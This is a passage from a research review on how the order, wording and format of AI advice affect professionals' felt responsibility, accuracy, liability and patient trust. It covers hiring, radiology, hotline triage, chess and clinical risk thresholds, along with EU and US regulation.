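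|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 5.68 | 5.70 | 5.67 | 5.72 |
| Advice-first | 5.54 | 5.62 | 5.77 | 5.76 |
| Judgment-first | 5.71 | 5.83 | 5.89 | 5.99 |

Felt responsibility was 0.13 standard deviations lower in the advice-first group than in the other two groups combined. The 95% interval runs from 0.52 lower to 0.26 higher, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate fall, of about 0.4 points on the seven-point scale, to a small rise. There is little sign in the averages of a fall that large, since participants who saw the ranking first felt about as responsible as those who never saw one.

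This result doesn't refute work-design theory, because the theory may predict an effect too small for the experiment to detect. If the correlation between autonomy and responsibility were entirely causal, then, measured in standard deviations:

change in responsibility = correlation × change in autonomy

If seeing the ranking first lowered participants' sense of autonomy by one standard deviation, which would be a large effect, their felt responsibility would fall by 0.27 to 0.51 standard deviations, given a correlation of 0.27 to 0.51 between the two. That drop is still inside the interval. Langer and colleagues did not measure autonomy, so we don't know whether the order changed it.

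The order did affect other feelings participants had about their decisions. Participants who judged first were more satisfied with their choices than the other two groups, by 0.46 standard deviations (95% interval 0.09 to 0.84). Their *self-efficacy*, or confidence in their ability to select personnel, also rose more over the experiment, by 0.69 points compared with 0.34 in the advice-first group and 0.45 in the group without advice.

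Langer and colleagues tested whether satisfaction was higher in the judgment-first group than in the other two, and whether responsibility was lower in the advice-first group. Because these are different comparisons, they don't show that answering first makes people more satisfied but no more responsible. We calculate from the published averages that responsibility was about 0.19 standard deviations higher in the judgment-first group than in the other two. That is smaller than the effect on satisfaction, but the experiment was too small to show that the two effects really differ.

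### Why felt responsibility hardly changed

Participants rated their responsibility at 5.72 on average, near the top of the scale. An increase could therefore have gone undetected, but the theory predicted a decrease, and the ratings had plenty of room to fall.

A better explanation is that the advice-first group still did most of the task. The recordings for each post lasted about six minutes in total. In the first task, this group took an average of 442 seconds, slightly longer than the 423 seconds for the group without advice, so most of them probably listened to all or nearly all of the applicants. By the fifth task, they took 260 seconds, only slightly less than the 277 for the group without advice. The theory's prediction seems much more plausible for a recruiter who has one afternoon to read 300 applications and might open only the ten that the system ranks highest.

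The ranking was also always right. Langer and colleagues wrote the applicants' texts to fit the three categories and checked with 25 other people that readers could tell them apart. A participant who saw the ranking first and then listened to the recordings would usually hear good reasons to choose an applicant from category A. She could agree with the system for her own reasons, so she had little cause to feel less responsible. The experiment had no bad hires, so participants never had to consider whether a failure was their fault or the system's.

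Langer and colleagues suggest that participants may have known that they couldn't transfer responsibility to a system. Participants in all three groups made the final choice themselves. If they based their answers on who had made that choice, the order of advice would not affect their answers. This explanation may apply even more strongly to professionals, whose responsibility is often a formal duty.

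Agreement probably explains much of the effects on satisfaction and self-efficacy. The ranking matched the judgment-first participants' initial choices in 84% of cases. Langer and colleagues think that participants took this as a sign that they were doing well, and suggest that a less reliable system might have confused them and removed the benefit. A system that tends to repeat the user's first answer, as the chatbot in the trial by Everett and colleagues did, could make people just as satisfied without giving them good reason to be. Satisfaction also differs from ownership, because someone can agree that "This was the right decision" while thinking that the system made it.

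It is uncertain how far these results apply to working recruiters. Langer and colleagues note that real hiring managers may be more aware of the consequences of a bad hire, and that time pressure may tempt them to follow a ranking. These factors could have opposite effects on how responsible they feel. The experiments that compared the two orders with veterinary radiologists and physicians did not measure felt responsibility. A stronger test would give professionals advice that was sometimes wrong, let them learn how their decisions turned out, and ask whether they felt they were just following the advice.

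### How jurors judge a missed brain bleed

In *The radiologist–AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims* (*Nature Health*, March 2026), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested how the workflow affects other people's judgments of a radiologist. They had 282 adults act online as jurors in an imaginary malpractice case.

AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case of a 50-year-old patient who arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Before giving t-PA, a drug that can make bleeding worse, the treating doctor must rule out bleeding in the brain. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed. The patient receives the drug and suffers irreversible brain damage.

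In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing that the AI had flagged it. In the other, she read it without the AI and then again after seeing the flag, and reached the same conclusion both times. The researchers told participants that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use, then asked whether she had met that duty. When she read the scan once, 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when she read it twice.

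The 22-percentage-point difference has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so the difference must come from how participants saw the process.

In an earlier experiment by the same team, more than 1,300 participants judged radiologists who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The table shows the brain bleed results from both experiments.

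| Experiment | What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | No AI | just over 56% |
| 2025 | AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| 2025 | AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |
| 2026 | AI found the bleed, radiologist read the scan once | 74.7% |
| 2026 | AI found the bleed, radiologist read the scan twice | 52.9% |

In the 2025 experiment, radiologists who missed the bleed fared considerably worse if an AI had found it. Also reading the scan without the AI seems to remove most or all of that disadvantage, because the figure for two readings is close to the figure for no AI. This comparison is rougher than the one within the 2026 experiment because the two experiments had different participants.

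The order may not have caused the difference. The radiologist who made her judgment before seeing the flag also read the scan twice, so participants may have given her credit for the extra reading. To separate these effects, the researchers would need a third version in which the radiologist reads the scan twice with the flag in view both times.

Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* acknowledges that the experiment did not investigate participants' reasons. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward the deliberate judgment of a double reading and see a single reading as passive deference to the machine. The first explanation is plausible, but the second doesn't fit the experiment, because the radiologist contradicted the AI in both versions. Participants may instead have thought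 that a radiologist who read the scan only once had dismissed the AI's warning too quickly.

A radiologist could feel equally responsible whether she reads a scan before or after seeing the AI's advice, but reading it before could give her a better chance in court. That first reading is evidence of care, even when both readings are wrong. In the trials that compared the two orders, answering before seeing the advice did not improve professionals' final accuracy.

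A record of the first reading could also count against her. If she correctly reports a bleed, then changes her answer after seeing that the AI found nothing, the record would show that she gave up the right answer. Neither experiment tested this case. According to AJMC, nobody knows whether a double reading reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

Bernstein told an interviewer for AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each radiology practice would have to weigh the time the extra reading takes against the lower legal risk. Penn State quotes his co-author Grayson Baird, who is concerned that the legal risk discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI. If they go along with a false alarm to protect themselves, patients go through unnecessary scans, tests and anxiety. A judgment-first workflow might make disagreement feel safer, but only if radiologists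 know that jurors judge it more favorably.

Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong may also reduce how much they blame the radiologist. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, half of the participants in the 2025 experiment sided with the patient, compared with a third of those who were told how often the AI's negative results are wrong. Bernstein says people who knew the AI's error rate were also more sympathetic to radiologists who wrongly disagreed with it. He suspects people otherwise expect AI to be more accurate than it is.

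Participants read a short written case and answered individually. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often radiologists would lose such cases.

### How patients judge a doctor who uses AI

Schaffernak and colleagues studied trust, which is related to attributed responsibility but distinct, because a patient can trust a doctor completely and still hold her responsible if something goes wrong. They asked members of the German public to imagine being the patient in four eye consultations, including a screening for diabetic eye disease and an emergency with a detached retina.

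In their first experiment, Schaffernak and colleagues compared kinds of AI support with 489 participants. Trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI and 5.37 when the AI only highlighted features in images of the eye, but 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. Asked what would increase their trust, some participants wrote that the doctor should reach her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's.

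The second experiment, with 570 participants, therefore varied the order as well. In the judgment-first versions, the doctor told the patient her own assessment before looking at the AI's output. In the others, she looked at the images and the AI's output together.

| AI support and order | Trust in the decisions | Trustworthiness of the provider | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
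| No AI | 5.17 | 5.28 | 5.54 |
| Highlighted features, seen together | 5.51 | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Highlighted features, judgment-first | 5.54 | 5.51 | 5.84 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen together | 4.87 | 4.86 | 5.38 |
| Suggested diagnosis, judgment-first | 5.35 | 5.36 | 5.67 |

When the AI suggested a diagnosis, participants trusted the decisions 0.48 points more if the doctor had given her own assessment first. When the AI only highlighted features, the order made almost no difference. This suggests that participants were more concerned about whether the diagnosis was really the doctor's than about the use of AI itself. Their written answers support this. Many worried that doctors would rely too much on the AI, and one participant found its use reassuring "only because the doctors stated their diagnosis beforehand".

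The order also affected how concerned participants were that the provider would overlook their individual circumstances. With a suggested diagnosis, this concern averaged 3.46 out of 7 when the doctor saw everything together and 3.07 when she judged first. The effect on willingness to follow the advice was less clear. Every imaginary consultation ended with a worrying result that needed action, so many participants may have wanted to follow the advice even if they had doubts about how the doctor had reached it.

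One of the consultations was about glaucoma, but the participants were about 25 on average, much younger than most people with the disease. The descriptions also left out whether the AI agreed with the doctor. A patient who heard the doctor give one diagnosis and then learned that the AI had suggested another might react quite differently.

In both the patient and the juror experiments, the researchers described the workflow to the people judging the doctor. In practice, a jury would need a record of the first reading, and a patient would need to hear about it from the doctor. If a hospital introduces a judgment-first workflow but doesn't record the first reading or tell patients about it, it shouldn't expect either group to view its doctors differently.

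### When EU law exempts systems that check finished work

The European Union's AI Act also treats some systems differently if they operate after a person has completed an assessment. The Act imposes extra requirements on "high-risk" systems, including those for the uses in its Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt an Annex III system that does one of four things:

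- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detects patterns in decisions, or departures from earlier patterns;
- does preparatory work for an assessment.

The third exemption applies only if the provider does not intend the system to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review".

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set narrow limits on this exemption. The person must have finished every necessary step of the assessment. The system may compare the result with past decisions, but it may not work out criteria from those decisions and propose a new assessment. A person must then review any discrepancy, using both the system's output and everything that went into the original assessment. The system should therefore give information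 about the discrepancy, not only flag it. A system that looks for unusual patterns in public officials' completed eligibility checks, for quality assurance, could qualify. Under the second exemption, a system may flag errors or contradictions in finished work, but it can't offer a substantially different solution.

Asking a recruiter to choose before she sees a ranking would not be enough to exempt the system under Article 6(3). The ranking in the hiring experiment was a new evaluation of every applicant, not a comparison with past decisions. It would probably also count as profiling, which includes automated evaluation of a person's likely performance at work. Article 6(3) never exempts systems that profile people, and the Commission adds that providers can't exempt a system just by requiring human involvement.

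The exemptions also do not apply to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), which covers AI in products subject to EU safety law, including many medical devices. A tool for detecting brain bleeds that falls into this category remains high-risk even if radiologists always read the scan first.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* amended other parts of Article 6 in July 2026 but left paragraph 3 unchanged. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the regulation also gave providers more time to comply with the high-risk rules, which will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

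## Calling the output a recommendation, an assessment or a decision

A hospital can change what it calls an algorithm's output without changing the model or the timing, and the wording can affect how closely people follow the advice. In one experiment, clinicians often followed a biased model when it recommended an action, but not when it only flagged a risk. There is far less evidence on whether wording changes how much professionals feel a decision is their own. The label may not change the legal position, because courts and regulators can look at how people use the output instead of what it is called.

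### Four things a label can convey

The label on the pneumonia patient's 60% risk can convey what the output is, what the physician should do with it, who produced it and who is responsible for the result. Any wording in this table could accompany that 60%.

| What the label conveys | Possible wordings |
|---|---|
| What the output is | "Risk assessment: 60%", "Triage recommendation: intensive care", "Triage decision: intensive care" |
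| What the physician should do | "Consider an intensive care review", "Confirm the transfer" |
| Who produced it | "Generated by AI", "Prepared by the critical care team" |
| Who answers for the result | "The treating physician is responsible", "The physician and the AI share responsibility" |

Real labels often combine several kinds of information. For example, "AI triage decision: confirm transfer" includes the source, the type of output (a decision) and the requested action, but not who is responsible. A physician who reads "decision" may also assume she needs a good reason to refuse, even if her hospital has no such rule.

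*Owning Decisions*, by the philosopher Zeiser (2024), gives a reason why the difference between a finding and a recommendation could matter for ownership. He argues that a decision belongs to someone if it reflects her own value judgements. He calls this *attributability* and distinguishes it from whether she can fairly be blamed or can justify what she did. His example is Susan, a recruiter who wants a diverse team and is wary of workaholics. She uses a tool that recommends applicants, but she doesn't know how it weighs experience against education. If she follows it, her choice rests partly on values she has never endorsed, so it is less her own. This would be so even if the tool's values happened to match hers, because she still wouldn't know what they were.

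A recommendation to move the pneumonia patient similarly includes a judgement about how much risk justifies using an intensive care bed. An estimate of 60% on its own leaves that judgement to the physician. But Zeiser argues that descriptive outputs aren't neutral either, since developers have already made value judgements about what to predict and which data to use. Renaming the output achieves little if its content stays the same, so "Assessment: transfer to intensive care" is still a recommendation.

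### Flagging violence or recommending the police

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) compared recommendations with flags. The researchers recruited 438 clinicians through North American hospitals, and 516 lay people. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. They were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

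About a fifth of the participants worked without AI. The rest saw output from one of two language models, one biased and one unbiased. The biased model was much more likely to suggest calling the police for African-American or Muslim men, while the unbiased model treated the groups alike. Some participants saw the output worded as a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw a flag, "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", when the model favoured police help, and no flag when it favoured medical help.

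The table shows how the model's suggestion to call the police, presented as a recommendation or a flag, changed the odds that participants would do so. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect.

| Wording and model | Clinicians | Lay people |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, unbiased model | 2.74 | 2.87 |
| Recommendation, biased model | 2.82 | 3.82 |
| Flag, unbiased model | 1.57 | 1.18 |
| Flag, biased model | 0.87 | 0.99 |

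For a clinician who would otherwise have a 30% chance of calling the police, an odds ratio of 2.82 would raise that chance to about 55%, while 0.87 would lower it to 27%. All four effects of recommendations were statistically significant, but the only significant effect of flags was that of the unbiased model on clinicians.

The size of this difference is surprising because the flag contained nearly the same information as the recommendation. Participants were supposed to call the police if they expected violence, so a warning of violence implied the same choice, though they had to draw that conclusion themselves.

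Without AI, neither clinicians nor lay people called the police significantly more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the biased model gave recommendations, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. When it gave flags instead, the odds ratios were 1.12 and 0.79, neither clearly different from 1. The results for lay people were similar.

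Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep their original, unbiased judgement. Their data are strong evidence that clinicians followed the biased model less when it used flags. The evidence that flags reduced racial disparities is weaker, because the published confidence intervals are so wide that the difference between 1.54 and 1.12 could be due to chance. The difference for Muslim men is more convincing.

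It is also unclear whether flags made people think harder or were easier to ignore. Lay people hardly responded to flags from either model, so the wording that protected them from bad advice also made good advice nearly useless. Clinicians, however, responded to the unbiased model's flags. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians ignored the biased model because it flagged too many calls to be believable. That would be a sign of good judgement, but the difference between their responses to the two models is borderline, and the analysis did not score decisions as right or wrong.

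Participants in the recommendation groups also saw advice on every call, while those in the flag groups had to infer from a missing flag that the model favoured medical help. The experiment therefore tested the wording together with other differences in how the advice was presented. It measured what participants chose, but not whether they felt the choice was their own.

### Marking a critical moment or naming the move

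Flags may be more useful to people who have the skill to work out what to do next. *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, describes an experiment in which about 300 chess players from 55 countries, ranging from amateurs to elite professionals, completed full games under three conditions. In some games, an AI named the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it marked those moments as important without suggesting a move, and in the rest it gave no help. *Stefanos Poulidis CV* dates the underlying working paper, *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration*, to 2025.

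Both kinds of help were better than none. Naming the move improved that move the most, but players then made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. Marking the moment improved that move less, but also improved later play. Expert players got more than 70% of the benefit of a named move from the mark alone, while novices often needed more explicit help.

Poulidis and colleagues think that players who received the move stopped thinking for themselves and were unprepared when the help ended. One player said, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating."

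Another possible explanation for the later mistakes is that the recommended moves led to harder positions, which would also take players longer. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) points out that a strong model's best action assumes the best possible follow-up, which people may not manage. A chess engine's move can lead to a position that is winning for a computer but confusing for a human. To separate the two explanations, researchers could recommend moves that players of each level know how to follow up, and see whether the mistakes persist. A physician who accepts a recommended treatment that she has never managed could run into the same difficulty.

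This experiment is a weaker test of wording than the hotline experiment, because naming a move gives the player much more information than marking the moment does. It also measured quality of play but not ownership.

In a study described in *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a project page on Poulidis's website, more than 200 chess-club students trained for 12 weeks on an app that alerted them to important positions. Some could also press a button to see the best move. Those students improved by 30%, compared with 64% for the others, and reported a lower sense of accomplishment. They also played fewer training games, which may explain part of both results. Accomplishment differs from ownership, but someone who feels she achieved less may also feel that the moves were less her own.

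### Telling physicians who is responsible

Liu and Wu, whose prompts about responsibility improved physicians' diagnoses, also tested what happens when physicians share responsibility with the AI. They randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four groups, and 96 remained after attention checks. The physicians diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination. For each case they gave their own diagnosis, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning, and could revise their answer if the two diagnoses differed.

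One group learned that they shared responsibility equally with the AI, according to the trial's registry entry, *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (ISRCTN, 2026). The table compares this group with the other three.

| Message about responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 0.150 |
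| Physician alone | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Shared equally with the AI | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Prompts during disagreement | 71.7% | 0.040 |

The last column shows the gap between confidence and accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1, so a smaller number is better. The gap was probably mostly overconfidence. If so, the physicians who shared responsibility with the AI were about 88% confident on average but right only half the time.

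The evidence that sharing responsibility worsened confidence is strong, but that on accuracy is less certain. Physicians who shared responsibility were 10 points less accurate than those with sole responsibility (P = 0.047) and about as far behind the control group (P = 0.07). Liu and Wu suggest that physicians may have made less effort because they felt less responsible, but they did not measure effort or how responsible physicians felt.

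The prompts raised accuracy by 12.5 points compared with the control group (95% interval, 4 to 21). Physicians who saw the prompts and those who shared responsibility with the AI both changed their diagnoses more often than the other two groups. All four groups started with similar accuracy, so the 22-point gap between the prompted group and the shared-responsibility group must come mainly from which diagnoses they changed. The prompts may have helped physicians tell good advice from bad. No experiment has shown that simply answering before seeing the advice helps in this way.

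We can't yet credit the words about responsibility, though, because the prompts also appeared at a particular moment and encouraged physicians to verify and reconsider their answers. A message such as "Please check this case again" might have worked just as well. The groups were also small, and the session took about ten minutes. Liu and Wu warn that physicians might stop noticing the prompts over time.

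The study's closest measure of ownership was a question about credit for the diagnoses. Physicians in the prompted and shared-responsibility groups claimed less credit than those in the other two groups. The most accurate group was among those that claimed less, so a hospital that wanted both accuracy and ownership might have to give up some of one to get more of the other.

### Sharing the work without sharing the blame

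The finding that physicians may check less carefully when an AI shares responsibility seems to conflict with another finding, that people tend to take more blame when they work with an AI than with a human colleague. Nyilasy and colleagues call this tendency *AI-induced human responsibility* and looked for its cause in later studies.

In the second study, 602 lay people read about a bank employee whose team had made a mistake. They assigned the employee about 12 points more responsibility out of 100 when the other team member was an AI rather than a human. They also thought the employee had more autonomy relative to an AI than to a human colleague, and in a statistical analysis this accounted for 5 of the 12 points. It made no detectable difference whether the team had falsified clients' financial information or made the less serious mistake of putting the wrong numbers on their files.

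In the third study, 296 people imagined being the employee. It tested whether people took the blame because AI threatened their sense of worth at work, but those who felt more threatened took slightly less responsibility. The fourth study found no sign that beliefs about whether the AI has a mind explained the effect.

The autonomy explanation is plausible but not proven. Participants rated responsibility first and autonomy afterwards, so some may have decided the employee was to blame and then rated her as more autonomous to match. The studies were also not preregistered.

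The two sets of results can both be right because Liu and Wu studied physicians who were still working on a case, whereas the bank studies asked people to look back on a mistake. An employee might check a case less carefully because an AI shares the responsibility, then blame herself when something goes wrong because she doesn't think an AI can really be responsible. If so, a hospital that tells physicians they share responsibility with an AI could make them check less carefully without relieving them of much blame. Nobody seems to have tested this by following the same people from the decision to its outcome.

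### Saying whether an AI or an expert produced the advice

Earlier research often focused on labels that name the source of the advice. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine to diagnose eight chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Human experts had produced all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

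Radiologists rated the same advice about half a point higher when they thought a person, rather than an AI, had written it. The other physicians' ratings did not differ significantly. The label had no detectable effect on diagnostic accuracy in either group, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. Radiologists seem to have relied on the advice about as much when they thought it came from an AI, even though they rated it lower.

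The accuracy of the advice mattered far more. Among the radiologists, 28% gave the wrong diagnosis both times they received wrong advice, as did 42% of the other physicians. Some would probably have been wrong without advice, but the experiment had no unaided group to show how many.

These ratings reflect attitudes to AI in 2021, and radiologists today may well answer differently. Even so, the ratings did not match behaviour, so if a hospital renames its tool and staff think better of it, they may not be using it any differently.

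### What a test of the words alone would need

No experiment seems to have varied only whether the output is called an assessment, a recommendation or a decision, and then measured ownership. The hotline experiment comes closest, but it changed more than one word and didn't measure ownership.

A better test would show professionals the same output at the same point in their work and change only the noun, for instance "Triage assessment: intensive care" and "Triage decision: intensive care". All participants would need the same explicit rules about overriding the output. Otherwise, those who saw "decision" might follow the advice because they expected to get in trouble for rejecting it. The test would also need to include some wrong advice and a comparison group that works without the output.

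The questions should cover whose reasons led to the decision, because ratings of responsibility alone would probably miss the effect. At the end, researchers should check whether participants remember what the output was called. If most never noticed the word, a null result would mean little.

The experiment would also have to be large. For a standard comparison of two groups, with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect:

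people needed per group ≈ 16 / d²

Changing one word would probably have a small effect. If the groups differ by 0.2 standard deviations (*d* = 0.2), each group needs about 400 people, so a test of three words would need about 1,200 professionals. Groups of 24, like those in the responsibility experiment, can reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Showing every participant all three words would reduce the number needed, but participants might notice the change and guess what the researchers were testing.

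### When a score counts as a decision

Companies that sell risk scores often describe them as information and leave the decision to the customer. That description may be wrong under European Union law. Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation, as Zeiser quotes it, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects.

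The EU's Court of Justice considered what counts as such a decision in its SCHUFA ruling (C-634/21) of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a score estimating how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and the bank had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that its customers made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a customer such as a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, an inadequate score almost always led the bank to refuse a consumer loan.

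The judges were concerned that applicants would face a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. An applicant could not then demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The ruling doesn't ban all such scoring, because the regulation permits solely automated decisions in some circumstances, such as with the person's explicit consent, subject to safeguards.

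A company therefore can't settle the question by calling its output a score or an assessment, because the answer depends on what its customers do with the output. The court did not set a percentage of cases above which a bank draws strongly on a score. A high rate of agreement with the score would not be conclusive, because loan officers might reach the same answers without it. A bank would be in a better position if it could show that its staff assess applications themselves and sometimes depart from the score. The ruling doesn't depend on whether a loan officer feels that a refusal was her own decision.

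US law applies a different test to medical software. It exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device, and the exemption explicitly covers software that gives health professionals recommendations. But Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the software must be intended to let professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendations themselves. The exemption also excludes software that analyses medical images, so a company couldn't get software that detects brain bleeds on scans exempted by calling its output a recommendation.

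The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued on 6 January. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, exempt software previously had to offer a list of treatment recommendations, but the FDA now says it won't enforce device requirements against software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation, if the software meets the other conditions.

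"Intensive care review recommended" could therefore be acceptable as the only suggestion on the screen, but the pneumonia tool might still fail the independent review condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that, in the FDA's view, software intended for time-critical decisions might not allow such a review. The guidance doesn't define "time-critical", so it is unclear whether a 24-hour forecast would count.

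The American test depends mainly on whether the software is designed to let a clinician check the advice, while the SCHUFA ruling depends on how strongly people draw on the score in practice. A tool could display all its reasons and satisfy the FDA's condition even if physicians rarely read them. Under the European court's approach, what the company calls an assessment could count as a decision if people habitually accept it without checking.

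## Risk shown as a probability or as a category

The pneumonia tool can display "60%" or "high risk". The category is quicker to read, but someone has to decide where "high" begins, which depends on how the harm of needless treatment compares with the benefit of needed treatment. A physician who sees the probability has to make that judgment herself, but if she sees only the category, the tool's designer or the hospital has already made it for her. This is a good reason to expect the format to affect ownership, but no experiment seems to have tested this. Researchers have measured people's estimates of risk, which often change with the format, and their decisions, which change less often.

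### How a probability becomes a category

Suppose the hospital sets the software to display "low" for patients with a risk below 10%, "medium" for those from 10% to 30%, and "high" for those above 30%. Patients at 31% and 80% both appear as "high", although the second is far more likely to need intensive care. A patient at 29% appears as "medium", despite having almost the same risk as the patient at 31%.

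The same thing happens when one patient's risk changes. An overnight rise from 29% to 31% switches the display from "medium" to "high", which may alarm the ward needlessly. But a further rise to 80% leaves the display unchanged, so the staff may not notice that the patient is getting much worse.

The name of a category can also mislead. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, give the example of a woman with a 30% risk of cancer who counts as "low-risk" because the cut-off is higher. Among 100 women like her, about 30 would have cancer, and a doctor who knew this might treat her differently.

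### When the most likely diagnosis hides the risk

Some tools display only the most likely diagnosis and no risk. Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, use an invented patient with chest discomfort to show what this can hide. The table gives the probability of each possible cause and the 30-day risk of death or cardiac arrest for patients who have it.

| Cause | Probability | Risk with this cause | Deaths or arrests per 1,000 such patients |
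|---|---|---|---|
| Reflux | 52% | 0.1% | 0.5 |
| Muscle or bone pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.2 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 18% | 15% | 27 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 8% | 10% | 8 |
| Aortic dissection | 4% | 50% | 20 |

A tool that displays "reflux" has picked the most likely cause correctly. A physician who then looks up the risk for patients with reflux will find 1 in 1,000. But this patient only probably has reflux, so his risk is an average over all five causes:

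patient's risk = sum of (probability of each cause × risk with that cause)

This comes to 5.6%, more than fifty times the risk for reflux. Aortic dissection accounts for over a third of it, despite having a probability of only 4%. Adding the model's 52% confidence in reflux wouldn't solve the problem, because the risk depends on which other causes make up the remaining 48%.

The average can also be wrong, because it leaves out anything besides the cause that affects the patient's risk. It would be too low for someone unusually frail. Humpherys and Jones chose the numbers as an illustration, not as estimates of real clinical risks.

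Humpherys and Jones's second example is a breast scan that an AI rates 70% likely to belong in the category "probably benign" and 30% likely to belong in a more suspicious one. If the cancer risks in the two categories are 1% and 6%, the patient's risk is 2.5%, which is above the ceiling of about 2% for "probably benign". Humpherys and Jones don't recommend moving the scan to the other category. The 2% ceiling applies to scans that a radiologist has placed in the category, and a small error in the assumed risks could erase the difference.

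### The value judgment in a cut-off

The threshold model makes the judgment behind a cut-off explicit. According to *How do physicians decide to treat*, there must be some probability of disease at which a physician is indifferent between treating and not treating. She treats only when the probability is above that threshold.

Let *p* be the probability that a patient needs treatment, *H* the harm of treating someone needlessly, and *B* the benefit of treating someone who needs it. Treatment has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. It is worthwhile when:

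p × B > (1 − p) × H

which is the same as:

p > H / (H + B)

A cut-off of 30% therefore makes sense only if the benefit of a needed transfer to intensive care is about 2.3 times the harm of a needless one (0.7 / 0.3). A cut-off of 50% implies that the benefit and harm are equal, and a cut-off of 70% implies that the harm is about 2.3 times the benefit. A hospital with very few intensive care beds might believe this last ratio, because a needless transfer could keep out someone who needs the bed, but most hospitals probably wouldn't.

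The formula requires a *calibrated* model, meaning that about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% turn out to have the condition. It also requires someone to assign numbers to harms and benefits. Wynants and colleagues do this for ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They suppose that 95% of patients with a missed cancer would die or become severely ill, compared with 15% of those whose cancer doctors find, so the benefit of finding it is 80. Needless surgery seriously harms 5% of patients, so the harm is 5. The cut-off should therefore be 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%.

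Of every 1,000 patients like those in the ADNEX data, about 410 have cancer. The table applies the model's published error rates at three cut-offs to these 1,000 patients.

| Cut-off | Reason for choosing it | Cancers missed | Benign tumours classed as high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | Balances harms and benefits | 8 | 230 |
| 31% | Fewest errors in total | 49 | 89 |
| 50% | Cancer is more likely than not | 98 | 59 |

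Choosing the 31% cut-off because it gives the fewest errors in the data treats a missed cancer as no worse than a needless operation, so the choice is less objective than it may look. (With a perfectly calibrated model, this rule would give a cut-off of 50%, but real data rarely fit so neatly.) Lowering the cut-off from 31% to 6% would find 41 more cancers and cause about 140 more needless operations. Under the assumed harms, the lower cut-off would spare about 33 patients death or severe illness and seriously harm about 7.

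Professionals can reasonably disagree about these values. Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, asked postgraduate students with healthcare experience, most of them qualified doctors, to divide 100 points between the harms of acting needlessly and the harms of failing to act. For the decision whether to switch HIV patients to more expensive second-line drugs when resources were scarce, a group of 12 set an action threshold of 24%, and a group of 13 set one of 46%. When the second group repeated the exercise, its threshold fell to 42%.

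The thresholds also depended on how researchers measured them. They were around 50% when participants weighed the harms of treating for drug-resistant tuberculosis, but 36% when researchers inferred them from participants' choices about described patients. Doctors may therefore have no single fixed threshold for a designer to copy.

### Whose values the professional acts on
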